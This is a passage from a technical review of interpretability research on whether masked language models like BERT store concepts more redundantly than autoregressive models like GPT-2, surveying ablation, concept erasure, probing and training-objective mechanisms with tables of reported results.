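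These results do not establish that the vectors held gender in dozens of copies, as the four-neuron example shows. In case A, a probe that weights all four neurons equally uses the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing that direction erases all four copies in one round. A probe restricted to one neuron at a time would need four rounds. In case B, the first probe would also need one round and the second would also need four.

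Experiments with real vectors support this. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the gender experiments using the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. One projection along that direction did what took null-space projection 10 to 15 rounds. They explain that null-space projection used a support vector machine as its probe, whose direction depends mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the classes, so differences among the other words can survive each round.

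A later method, *LEACE* (2023), uses a closed-form formula to set the covariance between the hidden state and the concept to zero, without repeated rounds. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes, LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two classes. The minimum number of directions to remove therefore depends on how many classes the concept has, not on how many neurons hold copies, so a high number of rounds is better evidence about the probe than about redundancy.

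The table lists all the measures for the noise-free example. Only those that involve removing neurons and checking the answer distinguish the two cases.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient subset for a probe | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds of null-space projection, equal weights | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy minus synergy, any pair | 1 bit | 1 bit |
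| Score lost after removing one neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction among all four, on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Area under the confidence curve | 0.83 | 0.59 |

### The replacement value can do the damage

Zero is the simplest replacement for a neuron's value. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many texts, and resampling uses its value on another, randomly chosen text. Optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least harm:

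$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{L}(x;\, h_i \leftarrow a)\,],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on text $x$ with neuron $i$ set to $a$.

The next table shows the effect of each choice when we replace all four neurons at once, with the average loss over sports and other texts. For resampling, we take all four values from a single other text. The results are the same for cases A and B.

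| Replacement | Score | Probability of "sport" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 0 | 0.92 or 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Resampled | 4 or 0 | 0.92 or 0.18 | 1.14 |
| Optimal constant | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A model with no information about the topic does best by giving each text a probability of 0.5, which produces a loss of 0.69. Losing the concept therefore accounts for the rise in loss from 0.14 to 0.69, and the replacement value causes any loss above that. Zeroing biases the model towards "not sport" on every text, and resampling makes it give a confident prediction for the wrong text.

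The effect of zeroing also depends on an arbitrary choice of where zero falls on the neurons' scale. Suppose the neurons in case B had values of 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0, and the readout added 2 to the total. The model would give the same answers as before, but zeroing all four neurons would produce a score of 2, and the model would label every text as sport. Its accuracy on sports texts would still be 100%, although the hidden state would no longer contain anything about the topic. Mean ablation gives a score of 2 in both versions.

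Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that researchers generally do not consider zeroing a unit principled unless its default value is zero. Replacing activations with their mean is also a problem when the mean is a state that never occurs. For example, if the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, their mean is the circle's centre. Resampling keeps each neuron within its normal range, but it can combine values that never occur together, such as when one neuron indicates sport and its neighbour's value, taken from another text, indicates the opposite.

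Antverg and Belinkov showed how much the choice can matter in a real model. They changed neurons in multilingual BERT and recorded whether it still predicted the original words. They could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without raising the error rate in most of their tests. They then tried shifting the neurons towards another value of the concept:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,(q_i(z') - q_i(z)),$$

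where $q_i(z)$ is the neuron's average for words with label $z$, such as feminine, and $q_i(z')$ its average for masculine words. For grammatical gender in Spanish, zeroing 50 neurons in layer 2 caused errors on 1% of words. Shifting the same 50 caused errors on 49%, and in 37% of cases the model predicted the same word in the wrong gender.

So the model did respond to those neurons even though it could do without them, as we would expect if they carried spare evidence. If shifting them had also had no effect, the more likely explanation would be that the model did not use them. The 49% figure shows that the neurons can influence the prediction, but it probably exaggerates how much they do so on ordinary text, because the shifts were large. The factor $\alpha_i$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron, which moved its value by eight times the normal distance between the two genders.

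### A ranking can miss the neurons that matter

If a researcher removes the top half of a ranking and nothing happens, the model may be redundant, or the ranking may have missed the neurons it uses. Antverg and Belinkov found that the rankings which worked best for probes were not the best for changing the model's predictions. A probe that assumes normally distributed values usually identified grammatical categories most accurately, but its ranking had the weakest effect when they shifted the neurons. A much simpler ranking, by the difference between class averages,

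$$r_i = \sum_{z,z'} |q_i(z) - q_i(z')|,$$

tended to find the neurons that the model used. For English tense in layer 2, the effect levelled off after 30 neurons with this ranking and after 150 with the other. When they zeroed neurons instead of shifting them, there was no clear difference between the rankings, and in some tests removing the lowest-ranked neurons first had more effect than removing the highest-ranked.

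Comparing two models adds another problem, since the same ranking method may work better on one than on the other. If it found the important neurons in GPT-2 but not in BERT, BERT would look more redundant for that reason alone.

Another approach is to learn which neurons to change. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, studied an older type of autoregressive model, an LSTM with 1,300 units. They trained a mask $m$, which selects units, together with a vector $b$ of replacement values:

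$$\hat{h} = (1-m) \odot h + m \odot b.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Training adjusted $m$ and $b$ to make the wrong form of a verb more likely than the right one, with a limit on the number of units and a penalty for disturbing other predictions. Changing five units at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb between singular and plural 89% of the time. Changing the same units at every word flipped it 99% of the time, using an average of 3.3 units.

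De Cao and colleagues suspect that the handful of units they found only set the model's memory of grammatical number, and that other units hold it later in the sentence. The number of units needed to flip an answer also depends on the direction of the flip. In case A, setting one neuron to 4 makes the model call any text sport, but making it call a sports text something else requires changing all four neurons. Optimal ablation looks for the value that does the least harm, whereas this method looks for values that do a particular kind of harm. Finding only a few units therefore shows that they can control the answer, not that the other units are dispensable or hold no information.

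Their repeated searches do offer weak evidence of redundancy. Over 25 runs with changes at every word, three units appeared in every solution, while three others appeared in 32%, 44% and 56% of solutions. Units that can partly substitute for one another would produce this pattern.

### The model may not use the copy that a probe finds

In a third case, each of the four neurons could hold a full copy of the concept, as in case A, but the readout might use only the first. Removing neuron 1 would then destroy the answer and removing the other three would have no effect, even though measures of content would show four copies. GPT-2's errors after ablation are consistent with this case.

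Tucker and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which a researcher edits the copy of a concept that a probe uses while the model relies on another copy. The edit has no effect, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not use the concept. To prevent this, Tucker and colleagues introduced the dropout probe, which is trained with dropout on the hidden state so that it cannot depend on a single copy. Editing the hidden state to change this probe's answer then alters all the copies.

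Tucker and colleagues tested this on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions, using ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Earlier work had found no sign that such a model used sentence structure. When they used dropout probes to edit the model's representation of that structure, its answers clearly changed. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so the effect did not come from greater accuracy. But in two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, even dropout probes had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that those models may not use sentence structure at all for the task.

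In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical concept by erasing it. They removed the concept from BERT's final hidden states by null-space projection and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for unmasked text, where BERT can see the word it has to predict and is right about 94% of the time before any removal.

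| Concept | Directions removed | Rounds | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 18 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 22 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 7 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 18 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the first row, erasing dependency labels did severe damage, but it left only 30 of 768 directions, and the control, which removed 738 random directions, did nearly as much. The part-of-speech result is more convincing because its gap from the control is almost 28 points. For phrase starts, a probe was right 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing the concept did no harm, so the final readout did not depend on it. Phrase starts also took as many rounds to erase as dependency labels, which is another reason not to treat the number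 of rounds as a measure of importance.

Erasing what a linear probe can decode also doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. After Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of erasure on word vectors, a small nonlinear network could still identify gender with 85% accuracy. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they might recover an erased concept too. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers on unmasked text, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. If an erasure does no harm, then, the model may not use the concept, or it may use a form of it that the erasure left behind. Erasure also works only on average over a dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses.

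More recent work suggests that current types of model use much less information than can be decoded from them. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) examined four autoregressive models and three masked ones. They split a layer's hidden states into components and learned a gate between 0 and 1 for each, with a penalty for leaving gates open. The gates had to stay 83.4% open in total to preserve what a trained linear map could decode through the model's output head, but only 6.6% open to preserve the model's own predictions, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points.

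The other 93.4% was not necessarily useless. A different 6.6% might have worked equally well, which would be redundancy. A gate can also be partly open, and later normalisation might restore some of the strength of a component that the gate turned down. The figures come from a single penalty setting and are medians over both kinds of model, so they don't show whether the training objective matters. They do show that a probe's success is a poor guide to how much of a hidden state a model needs.

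### Backup causes

Mueller connects these problems to an old difficulty in the philosophy of causation. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one cause at a time would therefore suggest that neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and case A is an example.

Preemption is a related situation in which one cause stops another from acting. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. A backup component in a language model works the same way. It contributes little while the main component is intact and takes over when the main one is removed. Ablating the backup alone therefore barely changes the output, and if the backup takes over completely, ablating the main component doesn't change it either. Researchers have observed this kind of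 self-repair among attention heads.

Preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher who has found the main component can remove it and then test the others again. With overdetermination, there may be no obvious place to start. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one component at a time to the set being removed, and also running the test in reverse by activating a component on inputs where it is normally inactive. The reverse test works immediately in case A, where setting any one neuron to 4 on a text about cooking makes the model answer "sport". This shows that each neuron is enough by itself to produce that answer.

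Mueller adds that, as of 2024, nobody had clearly demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, and each contributes measurably. If concepts work this way too, most real encodings resemble case B more than case A. A difference in redundancy between BERT and GPT-2 would then mainly reflect how much evidence each model has beyond what its readout needs. Comparing them would require the whole ablation curve, measured on both the score and accuracy.

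## Why might the training objective affect redundancy?

The training objective could affect redundancy in several ways, but no known mechanism fully explains why BERT's neurons would hold more copies of a concept than GPT-2's. Some mechanisms produce copies at several token positions rather than in several neurons, and some could either increase or decrease redundancy. Next-token training, which GPT-2 uses, can also produce copies. Most of the evidence concerns single steps in these explanations, and none of the experiments below measured redundancy in both kinds of model.

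### Replacing the current token with a forecast

An autoregressive model processing *catches* in *The early bird catches the worm* has to predict *the*. Once its hidden state encodes that an article or a noun should follow, the model no longer needs the exact verb at this position. A hidden state has a fixed number of neurons, so the model might overwrite information about the current token to make room for the prediction. The upper layers would then contain fewer copies of concepts that describe the text so far.

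Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested the first part of this explanation in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained three six-layer Transformers with 512 neurons per layer, one each on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation, using the same training sentences and starting weights. To measure what the hidden states held, they sorted those of the 1,000 most common tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the token.

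In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers, where the model must predict the token at that position. A second method, which checked whether similar hidden states came from the same word, showed the same pattern. The next-token model also gained and later lost information about the syntax to the left of the current word.

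The patterns held across several datasets and starting weights. Changing the objective altered the hidden states far more than changing the random starting weights did. However, the next-token model could attend only to earlier tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the attention mask. The masked model also trained for a fixed one million steps, while the others trained until they stopped improving.

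These results show that the two kinds of model keep different information, but they don't show how many copies each keeps. In the four-neuron example, a model could lose three full copies of a concept without losing any information about it. The result also depends on the concept. The topic of an article helps to predict its next word, so next-token training puts little pressure on a model to discard it. In the experiment by Haider and colleagues, the next token was the class label, so GPT-2 was predicting the concept itself. This mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect GPT-2 to be fragile in that experiment.

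This explanation predicts that, in the upper layers of an autoregressive model, the tense of the current verb should become easier to destroy by ablation, while the topic of the text should not. If both were equally robust at every layer, the explanation would be wrong.

### Hiding cues at random

Masked training regularly removes evidence from the input. Suppose any one of $k$ words in a sentence is enough to predict a hidden word, and training hides each word independently with probability $m$. A model that can use all $k$ cues has no evidence with probability $m^k$. At the common masking rate of 15%, a model that uses one cue has no evidence 15% of the time, compared with 2.3% for two cues and 0.3% for three, so learning a second cue helps much more than learning a third.

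Masked diffusion training rewards extra cues more. Because of the factor $1/t$ in its loss, every hidden share from 0 to 1 counts equally, and the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 t^k\,dt = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 50%, 33% and 25% for one, two and three cues. If hiding cues makes models redundant, masked diffusion models should be more redundant than models trained at a fixed 15%.

A next-token model always sees the words to the left, so it can rely more heavily on a single word than a masked model can. Voita and colleagues found signs of this when they blocked attention to one token at a time and measured how much the other tokens' hidden states changed. Rare words had an extreme influence at every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they trained another next-token model with a random word replacing each input token 10% of the time, the extreme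 influence disappeared. Randomly corrupting the input can therefore reduce reliance on single words even when the model is still trained to predict the next token.

But a model can use several words to detect a concept and still store that concept in a single neuron. The neuron's activation could rise whenever *early* or *bird* appears, and this would work however many of those words training hid. Masking removes words before the model has combined them, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for keeping the combined result in one place. Dropout does penalise this directly, because it switches off neurons.

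The best-known evidence on dropout in this literature comes from *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which applied dropout only to classifiers that used already trained GloVe vectors. GloVe is an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Sajjad and colleagues describe specialised frequency neurons in a GloVe model trained without dropout and more redundant information in one trained with it, which is easy to misread as meaning that dropout was applied while training the GloVe vectors.

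The vectors had 50 dimensions, and the classifiers predicted properties such as part of speech. Li and colleagues set one dimension at a time to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct label. Without dropout, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the classifiers, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, the classifiers relied on many dimensions, and performance did not drop. Both dominant dimensions correlated with word frequency. Dropout greatly reduced their influence on most tasks, even when neither was removed.

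The vectors already contained the spare information, and dropout only changed how much of it the classifiers used. This supports the idea that random removal during training spreads reliance over more dimensions, but it does not show that removal makes a model store more copies of the information. The result also does not involve masked words.

Varying the masking rate would test this more directly. If the mechanism is right, models trained with more hidden words should keep their answers after researchers remove more neurons, and so should autoregressive models trained with randomly replaced words. If only the models' reliance on particular words changed, the mechanism would affect redundancy among cues but not among neurons.

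### Scoring fewer tokens

An autoregressive model is trained to predict every token, whereas a masked model is usually trained to predict about 15% of them. BERT's training replaces 80% of these selected tokens with placeholders and 10% with random words, and leaves 10% unchanged. Out of every 100 tokens, the model therefore predicts 12 at placeholders and 3 at positions that contain a real word, and makes no prediction for the other 85.

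The amount of training signal therefore differs between objectives. In *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) trained the models in their smaller setting on 256 million sequences of up to 512 tokens. That is at most 131 billion tokens, of which a masked model predicts about 20 billion.

The training objective could affect redundancy because it changes how a model uses its hidden states. In an autoregressive model, the hidden state at each position must both predict the next token and supply information to later positions. These two functions share the same neurons, which may leave less room for extra copies of a concept. Most positions in a masked model only supply information to others, so they might have room to keep several versions of a concept.

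Spare room does not guarantee copies, however, because training encourages them only if they lower the loss. A masked model also has fewer predictions to learn from, so it might learn some concepts less well and have less to copy. The mechanism could therefore raise or lower redundancy.

Theory does not settle the direction either. Liu and colleagues derived upper bounds on prediction error for in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input, and the bounds were of the same order for both objectives. However, their idealised masked objective leaves out each example in turn and scores all of them, which removes the difference between the objectives in the number of scored tokens. The bounds also do not describe how the model stores information.

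Researchers could easily isolate this mechanism by training an autoregressive model with the loss computed on a random 15% of tokens, leaving the context and attention mask unchanged. If the model were no more robust to ablation than an ordinary one, even after being trained to the same loss, the number of scored tokens would be an unlikely cause of differences in redundancy.

### Dimensions reserved for the placeholder

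Masked models see a special [MASK] token throughout training but usually not when people use them to classify text. Meng and colleagues found that part of the hidden state may serve only this placeholder. They ran RoBERTa, a masked model with nearly the same design as BERT, on about 5 million tokens with and without placeholders. For each layer they calculated the effective rank, the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the hidden states:

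$$\text{rank}_{0.9} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i^2} \ge 0.9\right\}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th largest singular value of the matrix of hidden states and measures the size of those states along one direction. The effective rank was generally lower without placeholders, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

They also give a theoretical reason why placeholders must use directions that real tokens do not. All placeholders start with the same token vector and differ only in position, but by the last layer their hidden states must vary enough to predict any word in the vocabulary. If these states always remained combinations of the real tokens' hidden states, repeated attention would push both groups towards a single direction, leaving too little variety for those predictions. The proof leaves out feed-forward blocks and residual connections, but the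 measurements on RoBERTa include both.

To test the practical effect, Meng and colleagues built MAE-LM, a masked model whose main network never receives placeholders. A small second network, discarded after pretraining, adds them back and makes the predictions. This design closed the gap in effective rank and raised the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 85.2 to 86.1. The advantage in effective rank remained after fine-tuning on one of the tasks.

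The effect on redundancy depends on whether the reserved directions line up with individual neurons. If they are spread across many neurons, real text uses fewer independent directions but the same 768 neurons. The neurons would then tend to be more strongly correlated, as in the four-neuron example, where all the variation lies in one direction. The model would therefore be more redundant by measures of content.

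If the reserved directions line up with particular neurons instead, those neurons do little on ordinary text. Removing them would do no harm, so the model would look redundant without having any extra copies. This could distort an experiment that removes neurons at random. The effect would be the opposite in the experiment by Haider and colleagues, who removed the most active neurons first. The idle neurons would be among those left, so BERT would look more fragile.

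Comparing MAE-LM with a standard masked model trained on the same data would test whether idle neurons explain the robustness of masked models. If they do, MAE-LM should lose more accuracy than the standard model when researchers remove neurons at random. Adding a placeholder to the test input should also reduce the standard model's advantage, because some of its idle neurons would become active again.

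### The same concept at every position

More positions can represent a concept that describes the whole text under a bidirectional mask than under a causal one, because every position can use the full text. If a single word reveals the topic and is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of $T$ tokens, an average of $(T+1)/2$ positions can represent the topic under a causal mask, compared with $T$ under a bidirectional one. For a 100-token article, these figures are 50.5 and 100. If the concept depends on the final word, they are 1 and 100.

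If a researcher removes a concept from one position, such as BERT's [CLS], later attention blocks can restore it from copies at other positions. This can also happen in GPT-2, but fewer positions may hold the information.

This is a plausible source of redundancy, but it comes from the attention mask and not directly from the objective. It also concerns redundancy across positions, so it doesn't explain how many neurons at [CLS] encode the topic. If Haider and colleagues ablated BERT's last layer, these copies could not have helped the model.

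If copies of a concept across positions explain a masked model's advantage, the advantage should disappear when researchers remove the concept from every position at once. It should also shrink if the model keeps its masked objective but uses a causal mask, as in the models that Artetxe and colleagues trained. These predictions are easy to distinguish from those about neurons.

### Storing information early for later tokens

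Autoregressive models can also store information at several positions. When a model processes *bird*, it might compute something that does not help predict *catches* but will help predict *worm*. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Under their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, the features most useful for predicting the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

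To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot train earlier positions to compute information for it. In the first, artificial task, the model read a sequence of random numbers and at each position had to output either the current number or the sum of the sines of the previous ten. Calculating a number's sine as soon as it appears does not help with the current answer but makes later ones much easier. When 30% of the answers required the sum, ordinary training reached a normalised loss of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model calculated each sine in advance.

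On real text, the effect was much smaller. A GPT-2-sized model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model with no access to earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that breadcrumbs explain most of what Wu and colleagues observed. In the Pythia family of autoregressive models, though, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew as model size increased from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

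Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger effect in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, where they trained very small models on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Their models and data differ from those of Wu and colleagues. Their myopic training was also stricter, because it stopped later predictions from training the weights that attention uses to read earlier hidden states, which Wu and colleagues allowed. This may explain part of the larger gap. Even so, probes identified parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not depend on pre-caching.

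The amount of early storage also depends on the data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models on path-finding problems held comparatively more about later steps.

Rofin and colleagues also identified another source of copies. For a hidden state at a given position and layer, they split the training signal into three parts:

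$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The gradient that shapes a hidden state has three parts. The direct part comes from the next token's loss and passes through the hidden state. The pre-cached part comes from the losses of later tokens whose predictions use the hidden state through attention. The shared part does not pass through the hidden state, but it still affects what the model computes there because a Transformer uses the same weights at every position. A feature that is useful at one position can therefore appear at positions where it is not.

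They measured the direct, pre-cached and shared influences in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board make no difference to which moves are legal next, yet the model represents them. For these squares, the 95% interval for the direct influence was −4.7 to 2.7, which includes zero. The interval was 0.6 to 3.1 for the pre-cached influence and 2.9 to 9.9 for the shared influence. Shared weights seem to have contributed the most.

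Both sources of copies weaken the case that autoregressive models are less redundant, but masked models have them too. Masked Transformers also share weights across positions. A masked model makes no scored prediction at 85% of positions, so the direct part of the signal is zero there, and the model can learn what to store at those positions only from the other two parts. Storing information for other positions could therefore be even more important in masked training.

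Researchers have not yet established whether early storage creates usable backups. If it does, an ordinary autoregressive model should recover better than a myopic one when researchers remove a concept from the last position in a middle layer. The difference should be small in GPT-2 and larger in bigger models. If both models recovered equally well, that would suggest that the early copies do not serve as backups.

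### Dropout and model size may matter more

Sajjad and colleagues attribute redundancy partly to training choices such as dropout, and cite earlier work that found 85% of the neurons in pretrained models to be redundant. If ordinary training produces that much redundancy, the objective may make only a modest difference. In the GloVe experiment, Li and colleagues made classifiers rely on more dimensions without changing the underlying vectors. More dropout in fine-tuning could have done the same for the BERT classifiers, but the experiment does not show that dropout in pretraining causes redundancy.

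Model size could have a similar effect. A wider hidden state has room for more copies of a concept, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that larger autoregressive models store more information in advance. But a larger model can also use its extra neurons for new concepts, so it won't necessarily be more redundant. If dropout rate or width affected ablation curves more than the objective did, a difference between two models' curves would reveal little about their objectives, so paired models would need the same dropout rate and width.

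| Mechanism | Prediction that could fail | Where copies should appear |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast replaces the current token | In an autoregressive model's upper layers, tense becomes fragile but topic does not | Fewer upper layers of autoregressive models |
| Masking hides cues | More hidden words in training make a model more robust to losing neurons | Neurons, if cues stay separate |
| Masked training scores fewer tokens | Scoring 15% of tokens makes an autoregressive model more robust | Neurons |
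| Dimensions serve only the placeholder | MAE-LM is less robust than a standard masked model when neurons are removed at random | Correlated neurons, or no copies if neurons are idle |
| Bidirectional attention spreads the concept | The masked model's advantage disappears when all positions are ablated | Positions |
| Autoregressive models store information early | An ordinary model recovers better than a myopic one | Earlier positions |
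| Dropout spreads reliance | Matching dropout removes the gap between objectives | Neurons |
| Larger models have more room | Wider models are more robust under either objective | Neurons |

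## What do probing studies show about how widely concepts are spread?

Probing studies provide little evidence that masked models store concepts more redundantly than autoregressive ones. Most of the evidence compares BERT with XLNet and comes from three papers published in 2020 and 2021 by an overlapping group of researchers. One paper concludes that XLNet is more redundant than BERT and another concludes the opposite, largely because they measure different things. XLNet is also a poor substitute for autoregressive models such as GPT-2.

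### XLNet is only partly like GPT-2

The base version of XLNet has as many layers as BERT-base and as many neurons in each. Its permutation objective trains it to predict tokens one after another, but in a random order instead of from left to right. If $z$ is a random order of the $T$ positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{perm}} = -\mathbb{E}_z\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_1}, \ldots, x_{z_{t-1}})\right].$$

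For *The early bird catches the worm*, XLNet's prediction order might be *worm*, *catches*, *The*, *bird*, *early*, *the*. XLNet then predicts *bird* from *worm*, *catches* and *The*, so it has context on both sides, as BERT does. GPT-2 always predicts *bird* from *The early*.

Xue and colleagues present a proof that the masked diffusion loss also amounts to an average over all orders. XLNet's objective is therefore closer to LLaDA's than to GPT-2's. Like GPT-2, XLNet has no placeholders in its input, and each prediction can use the tokens that come earlier in the order. But when researchers probe XLNet, every position can attend to the whole text. The comparison with BERT therefore tests neither left-to-right prediction nor the causal mask.

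### How a probe ranks neurons

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* describes a linear probe that predicts a word's label, such as noun or verb, from all layers at once. Counting the initial token vectors as a layer, BERT and XLNet each supply 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. The probe's loss combines the L1 and L2 penalties on its weights $w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2,$$

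where $c_i$ is the label of word $i$ and $h_i$ its hidden states. For each label, the researchers sorted the neurons by the size of their weights, and then merged the lists into one ranking. To find a minimal set, they trained a new probe on the top neurons and added 1% of the network at a time until accuracy came within 0.5 points of the full probe's.

Neurons that carry copies of a concept can rank low under this method. Suppose ten neurons carry the same information and their probe weights must add up to 1. The L2 penalty is smallest when each weight is 0.1. A neuron with unique information and a weight of 0.3 would then rank above all ten.

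The researchers also chose the penalties partly to separate the best neurons from the worst. They maximised

$$0.5\,(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - 0.5\,(A_{\text{no penalty}} - A_{\text{penalty}}),$$

where the first two terms are the probe's accuracy with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons, and the other two are its accuracy with all neurons, without and with the penalties. If the bottom neurons do badly, this is partly because the researchers tuned the probe to make them do badly.

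A probe can also succeed by memorising words. As a control, the researchers gave each word a random label and trained the probe to predict it. With all of BERT's neurons, the probe identified parts of speech with 96% accuracy, but it also predicted the random labels with about 82% accuracy. With only the best 400 neurons, its accuracy was still 96% on parts of speech but fell to 64% on the random labels.

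### The two models need the same number of neurons

The researchers tested four kinds of label: parts of speech, semantic tags (such as location or event), chunks (short phrases such as noun phrases) and CCG tags, which describe a word's role in the sentence in detail. With all neurons, accuracy was between 92% and 96%. The table shows how many neurons each model needed, and the accuracy when the researchers set all but 20% of the neurons to zero without retraining the probe.

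| Label | Neurons needed, BERT and XLNet | BERT: top / random / bottom 20% | XLNet: top / random / bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 each | 90 / 28 / 17 | 92 / 58 / 45 |
| Semantic tag | 400 each | 84 / 64 / 59 | 91 / 72 / 25 |
| Chunk | 1,000 each | 89 / 76 / 67 | 89 / 75 / 47 |
| CCG tag | 1,500 each | 75 / 71 / 59 | 76 / 64 / 62 |

For each kind of label, BERT and XLNet needed the same number of neurons, to the nearest 1% of the network. If BERT had stored much fuller copies of each concept, it should have needed fewer. Neither model consistently did better with randomly chosen neurons. XLNet did much better on parts of speech and somewhat better on semantic tags, while BERT did better on CCG tags.

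The models differed in how they shared neurons among labels. XLNet used fewer neurons for each label, although the totals were the same. With 400 neurons and 44 parts of speech, for example, each label has about nine neurons if every neuron serves one label, but can have about 45 if every neuron serves five. A model that shares neurons in this way is more polysemantic, but it does not necessarily hold more copies of the same information.

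### The layers differ less than the rankings suggest

BERT's top neurons came from all of its layers, while XLNet's came mostly from a few. XLNet's top neurons for parts of speech were mainly in the lower layers. For semantic tags, the largest share came from the first layer after the token vectors in XLNet and from the middle layers in BERT. The paper therefore describes BERT as the most distributed of the models it covers.

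Two of the other models were ELMo, a recurrent network, and a Transformer version of it. Both combine a left-to-right next-token model with a right-to-left one, so their objective is closer to GPT-2's than XLNet's is. The best neurons for parts of speech were mostly in the lower layers of the Transformer version, as in XLNet, but were spread across every layer of ELMo, as in BERT. So next-token training does not always concentrate this information in a few layers, although ELMo has only three.

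The rankings may also exaggerate the difference between BERT and XLNet. A probe trained on all layers at once does not need the same information from two layers, so a layer can hold the information and still contribute few top neurons. The scale of the neurons also affects the rankings, because a neuron whose values are ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight to make the same contribution. Sajjad and colleagues note that neurons' values vary much more in some layers than in others, and recommend putting all neurons on the same scale before probing.

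Probing each layer separately avoids competition between layers. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) did this for BERT and XLNet, and counted a layer as redundant if its probe achieved at least 99% of the accuracy of a probe on all layers together. Averaged over the same four kinds of label, 9.75 layers were redundant in BERT and 8.75 in XLNet. So the information is available in most layers of both models, and BERT has only one more such layer on average.

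XLNet loses more information than BERT in its last layer, where its accuracy on chunks falls to 85.9%, compared with 93.2% for BERT. Voita and colleagues found a similar loss of information about the current token in their next-token model.

The result reverses for whole texts. Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on seven sentence tasks, including the film-review extracts in SST-2, and probed the state that summarises the input. On average, 5.4 layers pass the test in XLNet and 2.1 in BERT. They conclude mainly from this that XLNet is more redundant. These tasks are also closer to the ones on which Haider and colleagues compared BERT with GPT-2.

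However, a layer can pass without being a backup. If XLNet computes the sentiment of a review by layer 7, the residual stream can carry the result to layers 8 to 12. Removing the result at layer 7 would then remove it from the later layers too, unless they can recompute it. XLNet may have more passing layers only because it finishes this computation earlier.

### Where the figures of 85% and 92% come from

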